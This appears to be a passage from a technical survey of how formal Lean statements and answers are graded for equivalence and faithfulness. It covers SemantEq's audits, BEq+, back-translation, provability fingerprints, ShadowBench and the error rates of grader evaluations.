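| Change of variables | "For all a and b, a + b = b + a" | "For all b, 3 + b = b + 3" | No |
| Structural weakening | "Some number is prime and even" | "Some number is prime" | No |

A *rearrangement* must keep the same basic claims, such as "U is open", and each claim must affect whether the whole statement is true. This rules out adding a claim that is bound to be true.

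*Rewriting* uses a library theorem that ends in an equation or an "if and only if" to replace an expression matching one side with the other side. Li and colleagues call such theorems *bridges*. The example in the table comes from an olympiad problem about the average of 90 numbers. One formalization divides the total by 90, and the other divides each number by 90 before adding. Applying two bridges turns one formalization into the other, and neither bridge involves the trigonometry that makes the problem hard.

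A *change of variables* adds a new variable or replaces an existing one with a particular value. *Weakening* can drop part of an "and", add an alternative to make an "or", or replace a named example with "there exists". It can also add an assumption, or remove one that the other assumptions already imply.

Real translations often need several kinds of step. Suppose the reference says that every natural number has some property P, while the candidate says the same of every integer that is at least 0. The chain is:

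1. For every natural number n, P(n).
2. For every non-negative integer w and every natural number n, P(n). (This adds a variable.)
3. For every non-negative integer w, P(w converted to a natural number). (This puts a value in place of n.)
4. For every non-negative integer w, P(w). (A bridge says that the conversion doesn't change the number.)
5. For every integer z, if z ≥ 0, then P(z). (Another bridge unpacks "non-negative integer".)

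A different chain, with different bridges, leads back.

The program needs chains in both directions because changing a variable or weakening a statement can lose information. A chain can lead from "Some number is prime and even" to "Some number is prime", but not back.

The collapse depends on proving the other statement from scratch, and no step does that. From "5 is prime" we can weaken to "5 is prime or √2 is irrational", but no weakening then removes the part about 5. Li and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for chains without bridges. Compare these statements:

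- Every natural number is at least 0.
- Every natural number is at least 0, and every natural number equals itself.

The two statements are equivalent by logic and a little arithmetic. But the steps other than rewriting are valid whatever the symbols mean, so we can reinterpret "at least" as a relation that always holds and "equals" as one that never does. The first statement is then true and the second false, so no such chain leads from the first to the second.

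### What the library's equations contribute

The rest of the method depends on the bridges. SemantEq automatically accepts as a bridge every theorem in Mathlib that ends in an equation or an "if and only if", except laws of pure logic. This assumes that such theorems show which phrasings mathematicians regard as interchangeable, and Li and colleagues say that this isn't always true in Mathlib.

The definition is looser than it looks, because a bridge can be used to rewrite itself. The rule that x + y = y + x is a bridge. If we use it to rewrite its own left side, we get y + x = y + x, and the same rewrite in reverse takes us back. By the definition, "addition is commutative" then means the same as "y + x equals itself". Any bridge can be made equivalent to a trivial statement in this way. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that a bridge with conditions attached can connect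 any two statements that the library proves equivalent, if the library also proves the conditions. Once bridges are allowed, the definition does not prevent different theorems from counting as the same, so the working grader needs further checks.

### The search and its four audits

That grader, SemantEq-Eval, uses no language model. In each direction, it first applies the assumed statement directly. If this fails, it puts both statements into a standard form, takes them apart and matches the pieces, and finally tries rewriting with bridges whose sides resemble parts of the two statements. Half of the equivalent pairs in one test took two seconds or less on a laptop.

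Four audits guard against proofs that reach the goal by some other route. One runs before the search, and the other three examine what the search finds:

- **Relevance.** The program splits the goal into parts and tries to prove each part that the assumed statement doesn't assert, without using that statement. If it succeeds, it refuses the direction. This catches "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4" as a translation of "√2 is irrational". It should also catch "y + x equals itself".
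- **Proof-term grading.** The program looks up every fact in the proof term. It allows the assumed statement, rules of logic, bridges and a few harmless kinds of fact, such as 2 ≠ 0. A proof that simply cites the theorem about √2 fails.
- **Explosion check.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so two impossible statements imply each other. "Some natural number is both even and not even" and "Some real number is both zero and not zero" are an example. The program refuses proofs that work this way but allows ordinary proofs of a negation.
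- **Replay.** The program repeats the successful transformation without the assumed statement. If the proof still goes through, the statement wasn't needed and the program discards the result.

Because the audits read the proof term, putting the assumed statement's name in a script is not enough to pass.

### Results on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on the 1,303 ProofNetVerif test pairs that worked in their version of Lean. They scored both graders with the published labels and again after revising some of the labels:

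| Labels | Grader | Right acceptances | False acceptances | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 | 8 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval did slightly better on both measures with either set of labels. Its precision is probably a little below 100% in general. It made no errors in 242 acceptances, but a true error rate of about 1% would still be plausible, and Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance among the pairs they didn't score. In that case, the candidate assumed an extra ordering on a space and never used it, and the search constructed a suitable ordering that the reference didn't mention.

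Li and colleagues reviewed only pairs labeled "equivalent", so all 102 labels changed in the revision went from equivalent to not equivalent. SemantEq-Eval had accepted none of those 102 pairs. The number of equivalent pairs it correctly accepted therefore stayed at 242, while the total number of equivalent pairs fell from 471 to 369. That drop accounts for the whole rise in its recall from 51.4% to 65.6%.

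More computing time hardly helps. On a slightly larger set of 407 equivalent pairs, nearly nine times as much time added at most three pairs and left recall at 66.1%. Many of the missing pairs need a step that the search never takes, such as constructing a new object or proving an equation that the library lacks. BEq+ is also the better choice when the limit is under about 15 seconds per pair, since it then accepts more of these pairs.

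### A hundred pairs chosen to cause errors

Pairs of unrelated theorems are rare in ProofNetVerif, because its candidates are all attempts at translating the right problem. Li and colleagues therefore assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs, half from the benchmark and half constructed to be tempting. The table counts false acceptances:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | BEq+ | SemantEq-Eval | SemantEq-Eval without audits |
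|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ProofNetVerif | 50 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Candidate adds a claim | 18 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| Different theorem about the same objects | 14 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Contradictory assumptions | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 0 | 35 |

The total of 54 slightly overstates the contrast because Li and colleagues deliberately included all ten test pairs that BEq+ wrongly accepts. A fairer comparison uses only the 50 constructed pairs, of which BEq+ accepted 44 and SemantEq-Eval none. They built those pairs to match the failures that their audits target, so the test shows that the audits catch such failures, but not how often they would be needed.

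Each audit rejected some pairs that the other checks let through. When the audits were removed one at a time, removing the relevance audit let in 19 pairs, 15 of them with an added claim. Removing proof-term grading let in 8, removing the explosion check let in 3, and removing the replay let in 2. With no audits, the restricted search still rejected 65 of the 100 pairs.

### Proofs written by a language model

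A language model can take proof steps that the search can't, but it can also prove the goal from the library without using the assumed statement. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol write proofs in both directions for 511 pairs, 407 of them equivalent and 104 not equivalent under the revised labels. They used four prompts. One told the model that the shortest working proof wins and that it need not use the assumed statement. Another set no conditions on style. The other two asked it to turn the assumed statement into the goal, in one case by rewriting wherever possible.

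Lean accepted proofs in both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs with the shortest-proof prompt, and for 45 with the unrestricted prompt. A grader that checked only whether the proofs compile would have passed all of these pairs.

A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, then examined the proof terms. It treats a fact differently depending on where the proof uses it. For example, it allows a library theorem to justify a rewrite but not to prove the goal outright. It also checks which objects the proof substitutes into the assumed statement. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt, and between 309 and 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt. Its best recall was 81.1%, compared with 65.4% for the search.

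One rejected proof ingeniously derives the reference from a candidate that should be too weak to imply it. The reference states that in any *partially* ordered set, where some elements may not be comparable, a lower bound x of a non-empty subset is at most any upper bound y. The candidate covers only *linearly* ordered sets, where all elements are comparable. The model applied the candidate to the truth values, which are linearly ordered, with "false" below "true". It took an element a of the subset and used the one-element set containing the truth value of "x ≤ a". "True" is a lower bound of that set because x ≤ a holds. The truth value of "x ≤ y" is an upper bound because x ≤ a implies x ≤ y. By the candidate, "true" is then at most the truth value of "x ≤ y", so x ≤ y. Lean accepted the argument, which is valid, but SemantEq-ProofAudit rejected it because the reference does not mention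 truth values.

### Why the zero is partly built in

The zero out of 104 is much weaker evidence than it looks. ProofNetVerif originally labelled nearly all of these pairs equivalent, and 102 of the 104 are the pairs Li and colleagues relabelled. Of those, 88 were reviewed because no version of the search had accepted them and SemantEq-ProofAudit had certified them in one direction at most. A person made each final decision, but a pair could join this group only if the program had not accepted it, so the program was bound to score zero on all 88.

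The procedure was also unlikely to find false acceptances. If SemantEq-ProofAudit wrongly certified a pair in both directions, the pair would keep its "equivalent" label and count as a success unless a separate language-model screening flagged it.

One pair from outside ProofNetVerif shows how the program's verdict could influence the label. The problem is to find all functions from the positive real numbers to themselves that satisfy certain conditions. The reference builds positivity into the type of the function, while the candidate uses functions on all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions. A handwritten proof showed the two to be logically equivalent, and a strong language model also called them equivalent. SemantEq-ProofAudit kept rejecting the proofs, even after four rounds of revision, and Li and colleagues concluded that the candidate makes an extra claim because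 it states that the solutions are positive and the reference does not. That reading is defensible, but many mathematicians would accept both versions as translations of the problem.

Without this pair and the 88, only 15 pairs remain that could have changed the result from zero. The figures of 43 and 45 mostly concern borderline pairs that the original annotators considered equivalent, so they don't show that the model often proved unrelated theorems equivalent.

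Two results avoid the problem, and both favour SemantEq-Eval over BEq+. One uses the published labels, which people assigned before SemantEq existed, and the other uses the 50 constructed pairs. However, both test the search and not SemantEq-ProofAudit, the program that audits a language model's proofs. The language model wrote proofs only for pairs originally labelled equivalent. A convincing test of SemantEq-ProofAudit would give it model-written proofs for the constructed pairs and for the 832 test pairs that ProofNetVerif originally labelled not equivalent.

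An independent review supports the view that the published labels are too generous. Yu and colleagues reviewed 1,127 ProofNetVerif pairs labelled equivalent and disputed 340. A language model proposed the classifications and people checked them, without using any grader's verdicts. This suggests that relabelling was reasonable in general, but it doesn't confirm the 102 specific changes, because the two groups used different criteria.

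### Comparing statements part by part

Yu and colleagues' program, ACE, matches up the variables of the two statements, then has Lean prove that the assumptions are equivalent and, separately, that the conclusions are. If there are no assumptions, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality instead. ACE accepted none of their 50 pairs of unrelated statements.

Two different theorems can still match when only their conclusions differ, though. "If n > 0, then n + 0 = n" and "if n > 0, then n × 1 = n" have identical assumptions, and their conclusions are equivalent because both are provable, so the statements match by Yu and colleagues' definition. ACE is also strict about form. Of the pairs that Yu and colleagues' own review confirmed as equivalent, ACE labeled about 32% as different. In one of these pairs, the reference calls x "nilpotent" and the candidate says that some power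 of x is zero, which is what "nilpotent" means.

*ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a score for how similar the structures of two statements are. The score gives partial credit when no proof exists, but it doesn't come with a proof that anyone can check.

### Limits

All of these methods need a trusted reference. If the reference contains an error, a candidate that repeats the error passes, and one that corrects it will usually fail. Poiroux and colleagues had to correct 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean statements before using them as references.

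SemantEq's verdicts also depend on what Mathlib contains. If the library has a fact in only one direction, or lacks it entirely, the grader may reject a faithful rewording. The verdict could change if a later version of the library adds what was missing, even though neither statement has changed.

Finally, a rejection means only that no proof passed the audits, so the two statements may still be equivalent. With its best prompt, SemantEq-ProofAudit failed to certify 77 of the 407 equivalent pairs. For 57 of these, the model had written a proof that Lean accepted but the program refused, and for the other 20, at least one direction had no working proof. ACE can sometimes prove that a pair fails its definition of equivalence, and it reports "inconclusive" when it can prove neither answer. SemantEq has no third verdict, so someone has to read the rejected pairs to learn which candidates are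 wrong.

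## How is a formal statement checked when there is no trusted formal version?

When somebody asks a model to put a theorem into Lean, the grader usually has no trusted Lean version to compare the result with, only the original English text. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which the text says that there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the model writes a Lean statement that there are infinitely many primes. Lean can verify a proof of that statement, even though the statement isn't the theorem in the text.

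### Checking that the statement compiles

The easiest check is whether the statement compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed. The statement about primes would pass. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this check overstates success, using eight systems that translated 227 theorems from university textbooks. The share of translations that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher, depending on the system, than the share that also passed a check of meaning by two language models.

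The gap between compiling and passing both checks was largest for an agent that could read Lean's error messages and revise its work. Its statements compiled for 87.2% of the theorems but passed both checks for only 57.7%. Three people reviewed the 67 statements that compiled but failed the meaning check, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the meaning check.

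Some systems do much better. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts compared 494 Lean items with the 20 research papers they came from and judged 473 of them faithful. The other 21 all compiled with complete proofs, so Lean's checks did not detect the mismatches.

### Translating it back into English

In *back-translation*, one model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original text, and a second model compares the two English versions. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, first remove the comments from the Lean code so that the translator has to read the code itself. In the example above, the translator should write "there are infinitely many primes", which is easy to compare with "odd numbers" in the original.

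*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) asks the second model whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. The Lean statement earns 3 points if both answers are yes. If only the back-translation implies the original, the Lean statement is stronger than the text and earns 2, which counts as acceptable. Otherwise it normally earns 1. In strict logic, any theorem implies any other, so both answers would be yes for any two theorems. The method works only if the model takes "implies" in its everyday sense.

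A formal statement can be faulty even when its back-translation is accurate. When Mei and Douglas were formalizing a reference work on mathematical functions, one of their statements passed back-translation although its assumptions contradicted one another, so its proof established nothing. They now check for this by replacing a statement's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

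For formulas, they also have a program evaluate both sides at sample points. One formula in the collection is

Γ(s) × Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. A wrong sign would show up at once. But this check only tests whether the Lean formula is true. If the model had instead written Γ(s + 1) = s × Γ(s), another true formula about the same function, the numbers would agree perfectly.

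### Asking a language model

A simpler method is to show a language model the text and the Lean statement and ask whether they mean the same. Mei and Douglas compared several graders on ProofNet, using the labels from the *Ground False* audit:

| Grader | Share of accepted statements that were unfaithful | Share of faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.0% |
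| LeanScorer | 12.6% | 27.6% |
| FormalAlign | 80.0% | 97.5% |
| Mei and Douglas's combined checks | 9.2% | 14.7% |

The combined checks include the GPT-5.5 grader, back-translation, and the numerical and contradiction tests, and a statement has to pass all that apply. Adding checks can only reduce the number of statements accepted, so it lowers false acceptances but raises false rejections. On two other test sets, the combined checks again made the fewest false acceptances but rejected 38% and 45% of the faithful statements. When GPT-5.5 graded 16 ProofNet statements at a time, the share of accepted statements that were unfaithful rose from 14.8% to 19.6%.

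LeanScorer has a model judge each part of a statement separately. *FaithSieve* (2026) similarly uses separate scores for whether the mathematical objects match, whether implications run in the same direction, and whether assumptions and conclusions keep their roles. The total and every critical score must exceed a threshold, so a high total can't make up for a reversed implication.

FormalAlign, a model trained to judge whether formal and informal statements match, did badly here. It accepted only 20 statements, 16 of them unfaithful, though a different cut-off might have helped. *CriticLean* (2025) trained its graders by reinforcement learning on 4,000 examples, half of them correct, rewarding them when their verdicts matched the expert labels. For additional training data, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors from a checklist into correct Lean statements. They report that the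 trained graders beat many general-purpose models on 500 new pairs. Part of that test is easy, because 50 of the 250 incorrect statements don't compile and come with Lean's error messages.

Requiring two models to agree makes acceptances more reliable. The meaning check in *Beyond Compilation* passes a statement only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times, compared with 45 for LeanScorer. The majority confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. The reviewers are an imperfect standard, since any two of them agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations.

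A grader's rejections become less trustworthy as translators improve. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54. Two newer models reviewed the 54 rejections and found that only 4 were due to translation errors. If a translator makes few mistakes and the grader rejects a constant share of correct translations, most of the translations it rejects will be correct. The scores of strong translators then depend more on the grader's mistakes than on their own.

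Model graders can also accept far too many inaccurate statements. Bastounis and colleagues recount how Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI systems to check that the translations preserved the meaning. Members of the Lean community soon objected. One examined a book for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find any accurate formalizations.

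### Provability fingerprints

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to replace the model's opinion with proofs. They start from the idea that a statement's meaning consists of what it implies and what implies it. Their program tests a candidate against many small statements, called probes:

1. A language model reads the original text and writes probes, such as special cases and edge cases. It predicts how each should relate to a faithful translation.
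2. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and the program discards any that don't compile.
3. For each probe, Lean spends up to 30 seconds trying to prove that the candidate implies it, and likewise that it implies the candidate. The pattern of successes is the candidate's *provability fingerprint*.
4. The program compares this fingerprint with the predictions. It accepts a candidate if the weighted share of matches is at least 0.93, rejects it below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person.

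The paper's pseudocode includes only the first of the two tests in step 3, although its definitions require both. The method works without a trusted Lean version of the theorem, but it still depends on trustworthy Lean versions of the probes. A model writes those too, and may make the same kind of mistake that the program is meant to detect.

Mohammad and Sheikh call a change of meaning in translation *drift* and distinguish four kinds, labelled ∀, H, C and T. C appears to cover changes to the conclusion. The table uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K reaches a maximum. On the number line, compact means closed and bounded. The table's examples for quantifiers and assumptions come from Mohammad and Sheikh.

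| Kind of drift | Faithful | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers (∀) | Some x in K has f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K | For every y in K, some x in K has f(x) ≥ f(y) |
| Assumptions (H) | K is compact and not empty | K is compact |
| Conclusion (C) | f reaches a maximum on K | f is bounded above on K |
| Type conversion (T) | The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5 | The average of 1 and 2 is 1, because Lean divided them as natural numbers |

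The version with swapped quantifiers is trivially true, since we can take x to be y. The version without "not empty" is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. The English sentence that Mohammad and Sheikh start from doesn't mention empty sets either, so a faithful translation of it has to add an assumption the author left unstated.

Their test set, DriftBench, has 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements (though the paper's breakdown adds up to 2,132). To make the drifted ones, a program edited faithful Lean statements by fixed rules. The table shows how many each method caught when it wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful statements, or 2% for the compile check:

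| Method | Drifted statements caught |
|---|---|
| Flag what does not compile | 11.4% |
| Flag what Lean cannot prove in the time allowed | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Language model as grader | 63.3% |
| Fingerprints with general probes | 83.2% |
| Fingerprints with targeted probes | 89.6% |

The paper's abstract reports the 41.2% figure for compiling, but its results table reports it for provability. To get targeted probes, the program makes a drifted copy of the original text by a fixed rule and asks a model for statements that distinguish the two. The test therefore suits the method, because both are built around the same four kinds of drift. Even so, targeted probes caught only 66% of type conversion cases. On 384 real translations, the method's agreement with human labels (kappa 0.77) was lower than agreement between two experts (0.81) but well above a model grader's agreement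 with the labels (0.58).

### A definition that any theorem meets

Mohammad and Sheikh define a candidate F as ε-faithful to a text if

Pr[Lean's theory proves F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε

where I is a randomly chosen reading that competent mathematicians would accept. This definition inherits the collapse of provable equivalence. If the text states a theorem, every accepted reading is a theorem, and so every other theorem is perfectly faithful to it. Their own example of swapped quantifiers shows the problem. They call that version unfaithful, but it is true, and so provably equivalent to the faithful one.

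The fingerprints have the same problem, because with a perfect prover all theorems would have the same fingerprint. If the text says that there are infinitely many odd numbers, one probe might be "Some odd number is greater than 100". The theorem about primes also implies this probe, and every probe implies the theorem about primes.

Lean proved the 58.8% of drifted statements that the provability test missed. The fingerprints caught 89.6% of all drifted statements, so Lean proved and the fingerprints flagged at least 48.4% of them. Assuming that the original texts state theorems, the definition counts these statements as faithful. The program can distinguish them from statements that haven't drifted only because Lean sometimes runs out of time. In effect, it tests whether a candidate makes the probes easier to prove within 30 seconds. That is a sensible sign of related content, but the result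 depends on the prover.

Mohammad and Sheikh blame incomplete proof search for 63% of the false alarms and suggest a stronger prover. This would probably reduce the false alarms, but it would also let more of the drifted theorems through. Their mathematical guarantee has a related gap. If each probe has a chance α of exposing the drift, then

k ≥ (1/α) × ln(1/δ)

probes are enough to miss it with probability at most δ. The guarantee assumes a prover that never misses a valid implication. With such a prover, though, no probe can expose the difference between two theorems, so α is zero and the formula gives no finite number of probes.

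The fingerprints can also miss a false statement. One text says that a structure-preserving map between groups is one-to-one if it sends only the identity to the identity. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and passed every probe. The monoid version is false, because the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0 but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh catch the replacement with a separate check of the types in the statement. They class it as a change of convention, which they warn could contaminate libraries, but it also makes the statement false.

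### ShadowBench

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, also test a candidate against smaller statements, but they fix those statements in advance and have experts review them. They call them *shadows*. If T is the intended theorem, its shadows S₁, …, Sₙ must satisfy

T ⟺ S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ

For example, one theorem says that two derivatives, Dx and Dz, are zero at a saddle point. Its shadows are "Dx is zero" and "Dz is zero", under the same assumptions. A candidate formal statement passes if it compiles with a complete proof, implies every shadow, and follows from all of them together. A candidate that leaves out Dz doesn't imply the second shadow, and one that adds an extra claim should fail to follow from the shadows.

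This method still needs a trusted formal version, but nobody has to judge each new candidate by hand. The researchers prepare a reference statement in Lean, and a language model drafts the shadows from it. Lean confirms that the shadows and the reference imply each other, and mathematicians review the result. The model's first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and preparing the checks took about ten minutes per problem.

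The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the library and compiling, produced statements that compiled for 110 of them (61.8%). Only 20 (11.2% of all problems) passed in both directions, and 65 passed in neither. One of those 65 was meant to state Brahmagupta's formula for the area of a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle. The system's version *assumed* that a number K equals a certain sum of two triangle areas and then proved the formula for K. The proof was correct, but the theorem was no longer about the area of the figure.

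Two experts judged compiled statements from six other configurations. The reported percentages imply that they accepted 43 of 242:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 17.8% | 100% | 17.8% |
| Majority vote of three language models | 23.5% | 9.3% | 78.5% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% | 80.6% |
| ShadowBench's checks | 100% | 93.0% | 98.8% |

A grader that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts on 82.2% of these statements, more often than either BEq+ or the language models. The 98.8% is still impressive, and all three errors were false rejections caused by differences in naming. But 40 acceptances without a mistake are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent, and the experts did not judge the best system's output.

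### Proofs that ignore the candidate

Since both the candidate and the intended theorem may be true, Lean could in principle prove all these implications without using the candidate. ShadowBench limits this by running short proofs written in advance instead of searching for new ones. The instructions for writing them require each proof of a shadow to use the candidate by name and take the shadow directly from it, for instance as half of its conclusion. If the candidate is about primes and the shadow is about odd numbers, such a proof won't compile. In the other direction, the proof may use only the shadows.

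These rules help but leave gaps. They appear in a prompt, and Lean checks only that the finished proof compiles. As BEq+ showed, a proof can name a theorem without needing it. Han and colleagues warn that a check can collapse if the shadow's conclusion already follows from its assumptions. When a candidate uses different names from the reference, simple rewriting may fail, and a language model then tries to prove the relevant definitions or theorems equivalent. This brings back the open-ended search that the fixed proofs were meant to avoid.

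The backward check also has a gap, at least in the saddle-point example. By definition, it should show that the shadows imply the candidate, but the proof printed in the paper shows that they imply the reference's conclusion and never mentions the candidate. The proof would therefore still compile if the candidate claimed too much.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every case whether mathematical text makes sense, which is one part of this task. This can be even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all programs.

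Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. For some e, it defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1 / (nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n it doesn't, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution.

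A careless translation can hide the text's failure to define nₑ. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A model that uses this function gets nₑ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

The theorem is that if k is at least 9 and the list contains every polynomial with integer coefficients in these k + 1 variables, then no program can decide for every e whether nₑ exists, even with the help of an oracle that answers the halting problem. We could settle any single n by writing a program that searches for a solution and stops when it finds one, then asking the oracle whether the program stops. But if every n has a solution, checking them one at a time never ends. More complicated definitions of the same sort produce ever harder problems, without limit.

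This worst-case result rules out a program that always answers, and answers correctly, for every member of the infinite family. It does not show that any particular text is hard, and the example with x₁ + x₂ − n takes one line to settle. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or one that makes a mistake once in a million theorems. It also gives no error rate for ordinary textbooks, whose authors usually prove that the numbers they define exist. The mistakes in the Navier–Stokes formalization and in Meta's textbooks need a more ordinary explanation.

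We may also doubt that faithful translation requires solving this problem. We can translate "the largest prime is odd" into German without knowing whether there is a largest prime. The German sentence has the same fault as the English one, as a faithful translation should. We can do something similar in Lean by stating the existence of nₑ as an explicit assumption or by using a different function that requires a proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues require more of a translator, which must either produce a faithful version or report that none exists.

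## How is a content grader tested?

A grader's error rate depends on the pairs of answers it has to judge. BEq+, the grader for Lean statements, wrongly accepted about 1% of the non-matching pairs in ProofNetVerif, but 88% of the 50 non-matching pairs constructed for SemantEq to look like matches. Testing whether a grader is good enough for a particular job therefore requires pairs chosen for that job.

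### A test procedure

1. Write down when two answers count as the same, with borderline examples.
2. Collect questions, reference answers and candidate answers. The candidates should come from the kind of model that the grader will mark.
3. Add candidates that are true but do not say what the reference says.
4. Have at least two people label each pair "same" or "different" by the written standard, without seeing each other's labels or the grader's verdict. A third person settles disagreements.
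5. Run the grader, and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
6. Repeat the test whenever the standard, the grader's prompt or the models it marks change.

Without the first step, the labellers have to guess. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These differ if a problem asks for an exact value, but an applied problem that expects a rounded π could accept either. Rules on units also vary. The grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats units as an irrelevant detail, so a grader could pass "5 metres" when the reference is "5 kilometres". A prompt for science olympiad questions in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tells the grader to take units into account, so "5,000 metres" would pass and "5 metres" would fail. Labels that follow one of these rules can't fairly test a grader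 that follows the other.

The matching pairs should contain real rewordings. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a common shortcut of running the reference program through the grader to see whether it passes. If the same program produced the reference answers, its output will match them perfectly, whatever mistakes it contains.

### Why some wrong answers must be true

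Suppose a test of the Curie question has two matching candidates, "Warsaw" and "Warszawa", and two wrong ones, "Kraków" and "Paris". A grader that ignores the reference and checks only truth gets all four right, and so does a grader that compares content. To distinguish the two graders, the test needs candidates such as "Poland" and "she was born in 1867", which the truth-only grader accepts and the content grader rejects. More false candidates wouldn't help, because both graders reject every false answer.

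It is easy to make candidate answers that are true but don't match the reference. We can weaken the reference, or use the right answer to another question about the same subject. If the reference is a theorem, we can use another proved theorem about the same objects. The test should report errors on these pairs separately, because an average can hide them. If only 20 of 1,000 pairs are of this kind, a grader that checks only truth, and judges it perfectly, still scores 98%. Lee and colleagues used false references, which also detect a truth-only grader, but not a grader whose only fault is accepting irrelevant truths.

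### How one agreement figure hides two error rates

The legal question-answering study *Beyond Case Law* reports that its grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. The full results are more informative:

| | Raters accept | Raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Another grader could make the same number of errors on the same answers but with the two kinds swapped, wrongly accepting 10.8% of all answers and wrongly rejecting 0.9%.

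| | Legal grader | Imagined grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Share of good answers rejected | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Share of bad answers accepted | 3.2% | 38.6% |
| Score it gives the model | 62.1% | 81.9% |

The raters scored the model at 72.0%. One grader's score was almost ten points too low and the other's was too high by the same amount, yet their agreement figures are identical.

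If we want a single number, a better one is

share of good answers accepted + share of bad answers rejected − 100

with both shares in percent. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of AI agents, averages this score over tasks. A grader that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The legal grader would score 82 and the imagined one 60.

Testers can also look for patterns in a grader's errors. The legal grader often failed answers that gave more detail than a brief official answer, and it passed some generic answers that left out a specific body, such as the Ministry of National Defense. Some of its disagreement with the raters may have arisen because they could consult the relevant laws, while the grader had only the official answer.

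### How precision depends on the share of matching pairs

Let r be a grader's recall, f its false-acceptance rate (the share of non-matching pairs it accepts) and p the share of pairs that match. Then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Take a grader with a recall of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 5%, and give it 1,000 pairs:

| Matching pairs | Right acceptances | False acceptances | Precision |
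|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |

The grader is equally good in both rows, but its precision falls because it has more non-matching pairs to accept by mistake. A grader with 95% precision on a balanced test set may therefore have much lower precision on a very hard exam, where most answers are wrong.

When nearly all answers are right, rejections become unreliable instead, as they did when GPT-5.2 graded the newer translators into Lean. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three models were tested on two sets of mathematics problems, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 6.1% to 49.4%. If 6.1% of 1,000 answers were wrong, our grader would reject 47 correct answers and 58 wrong ones, so 45% of the answers it rejected would be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites an audit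 of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct.

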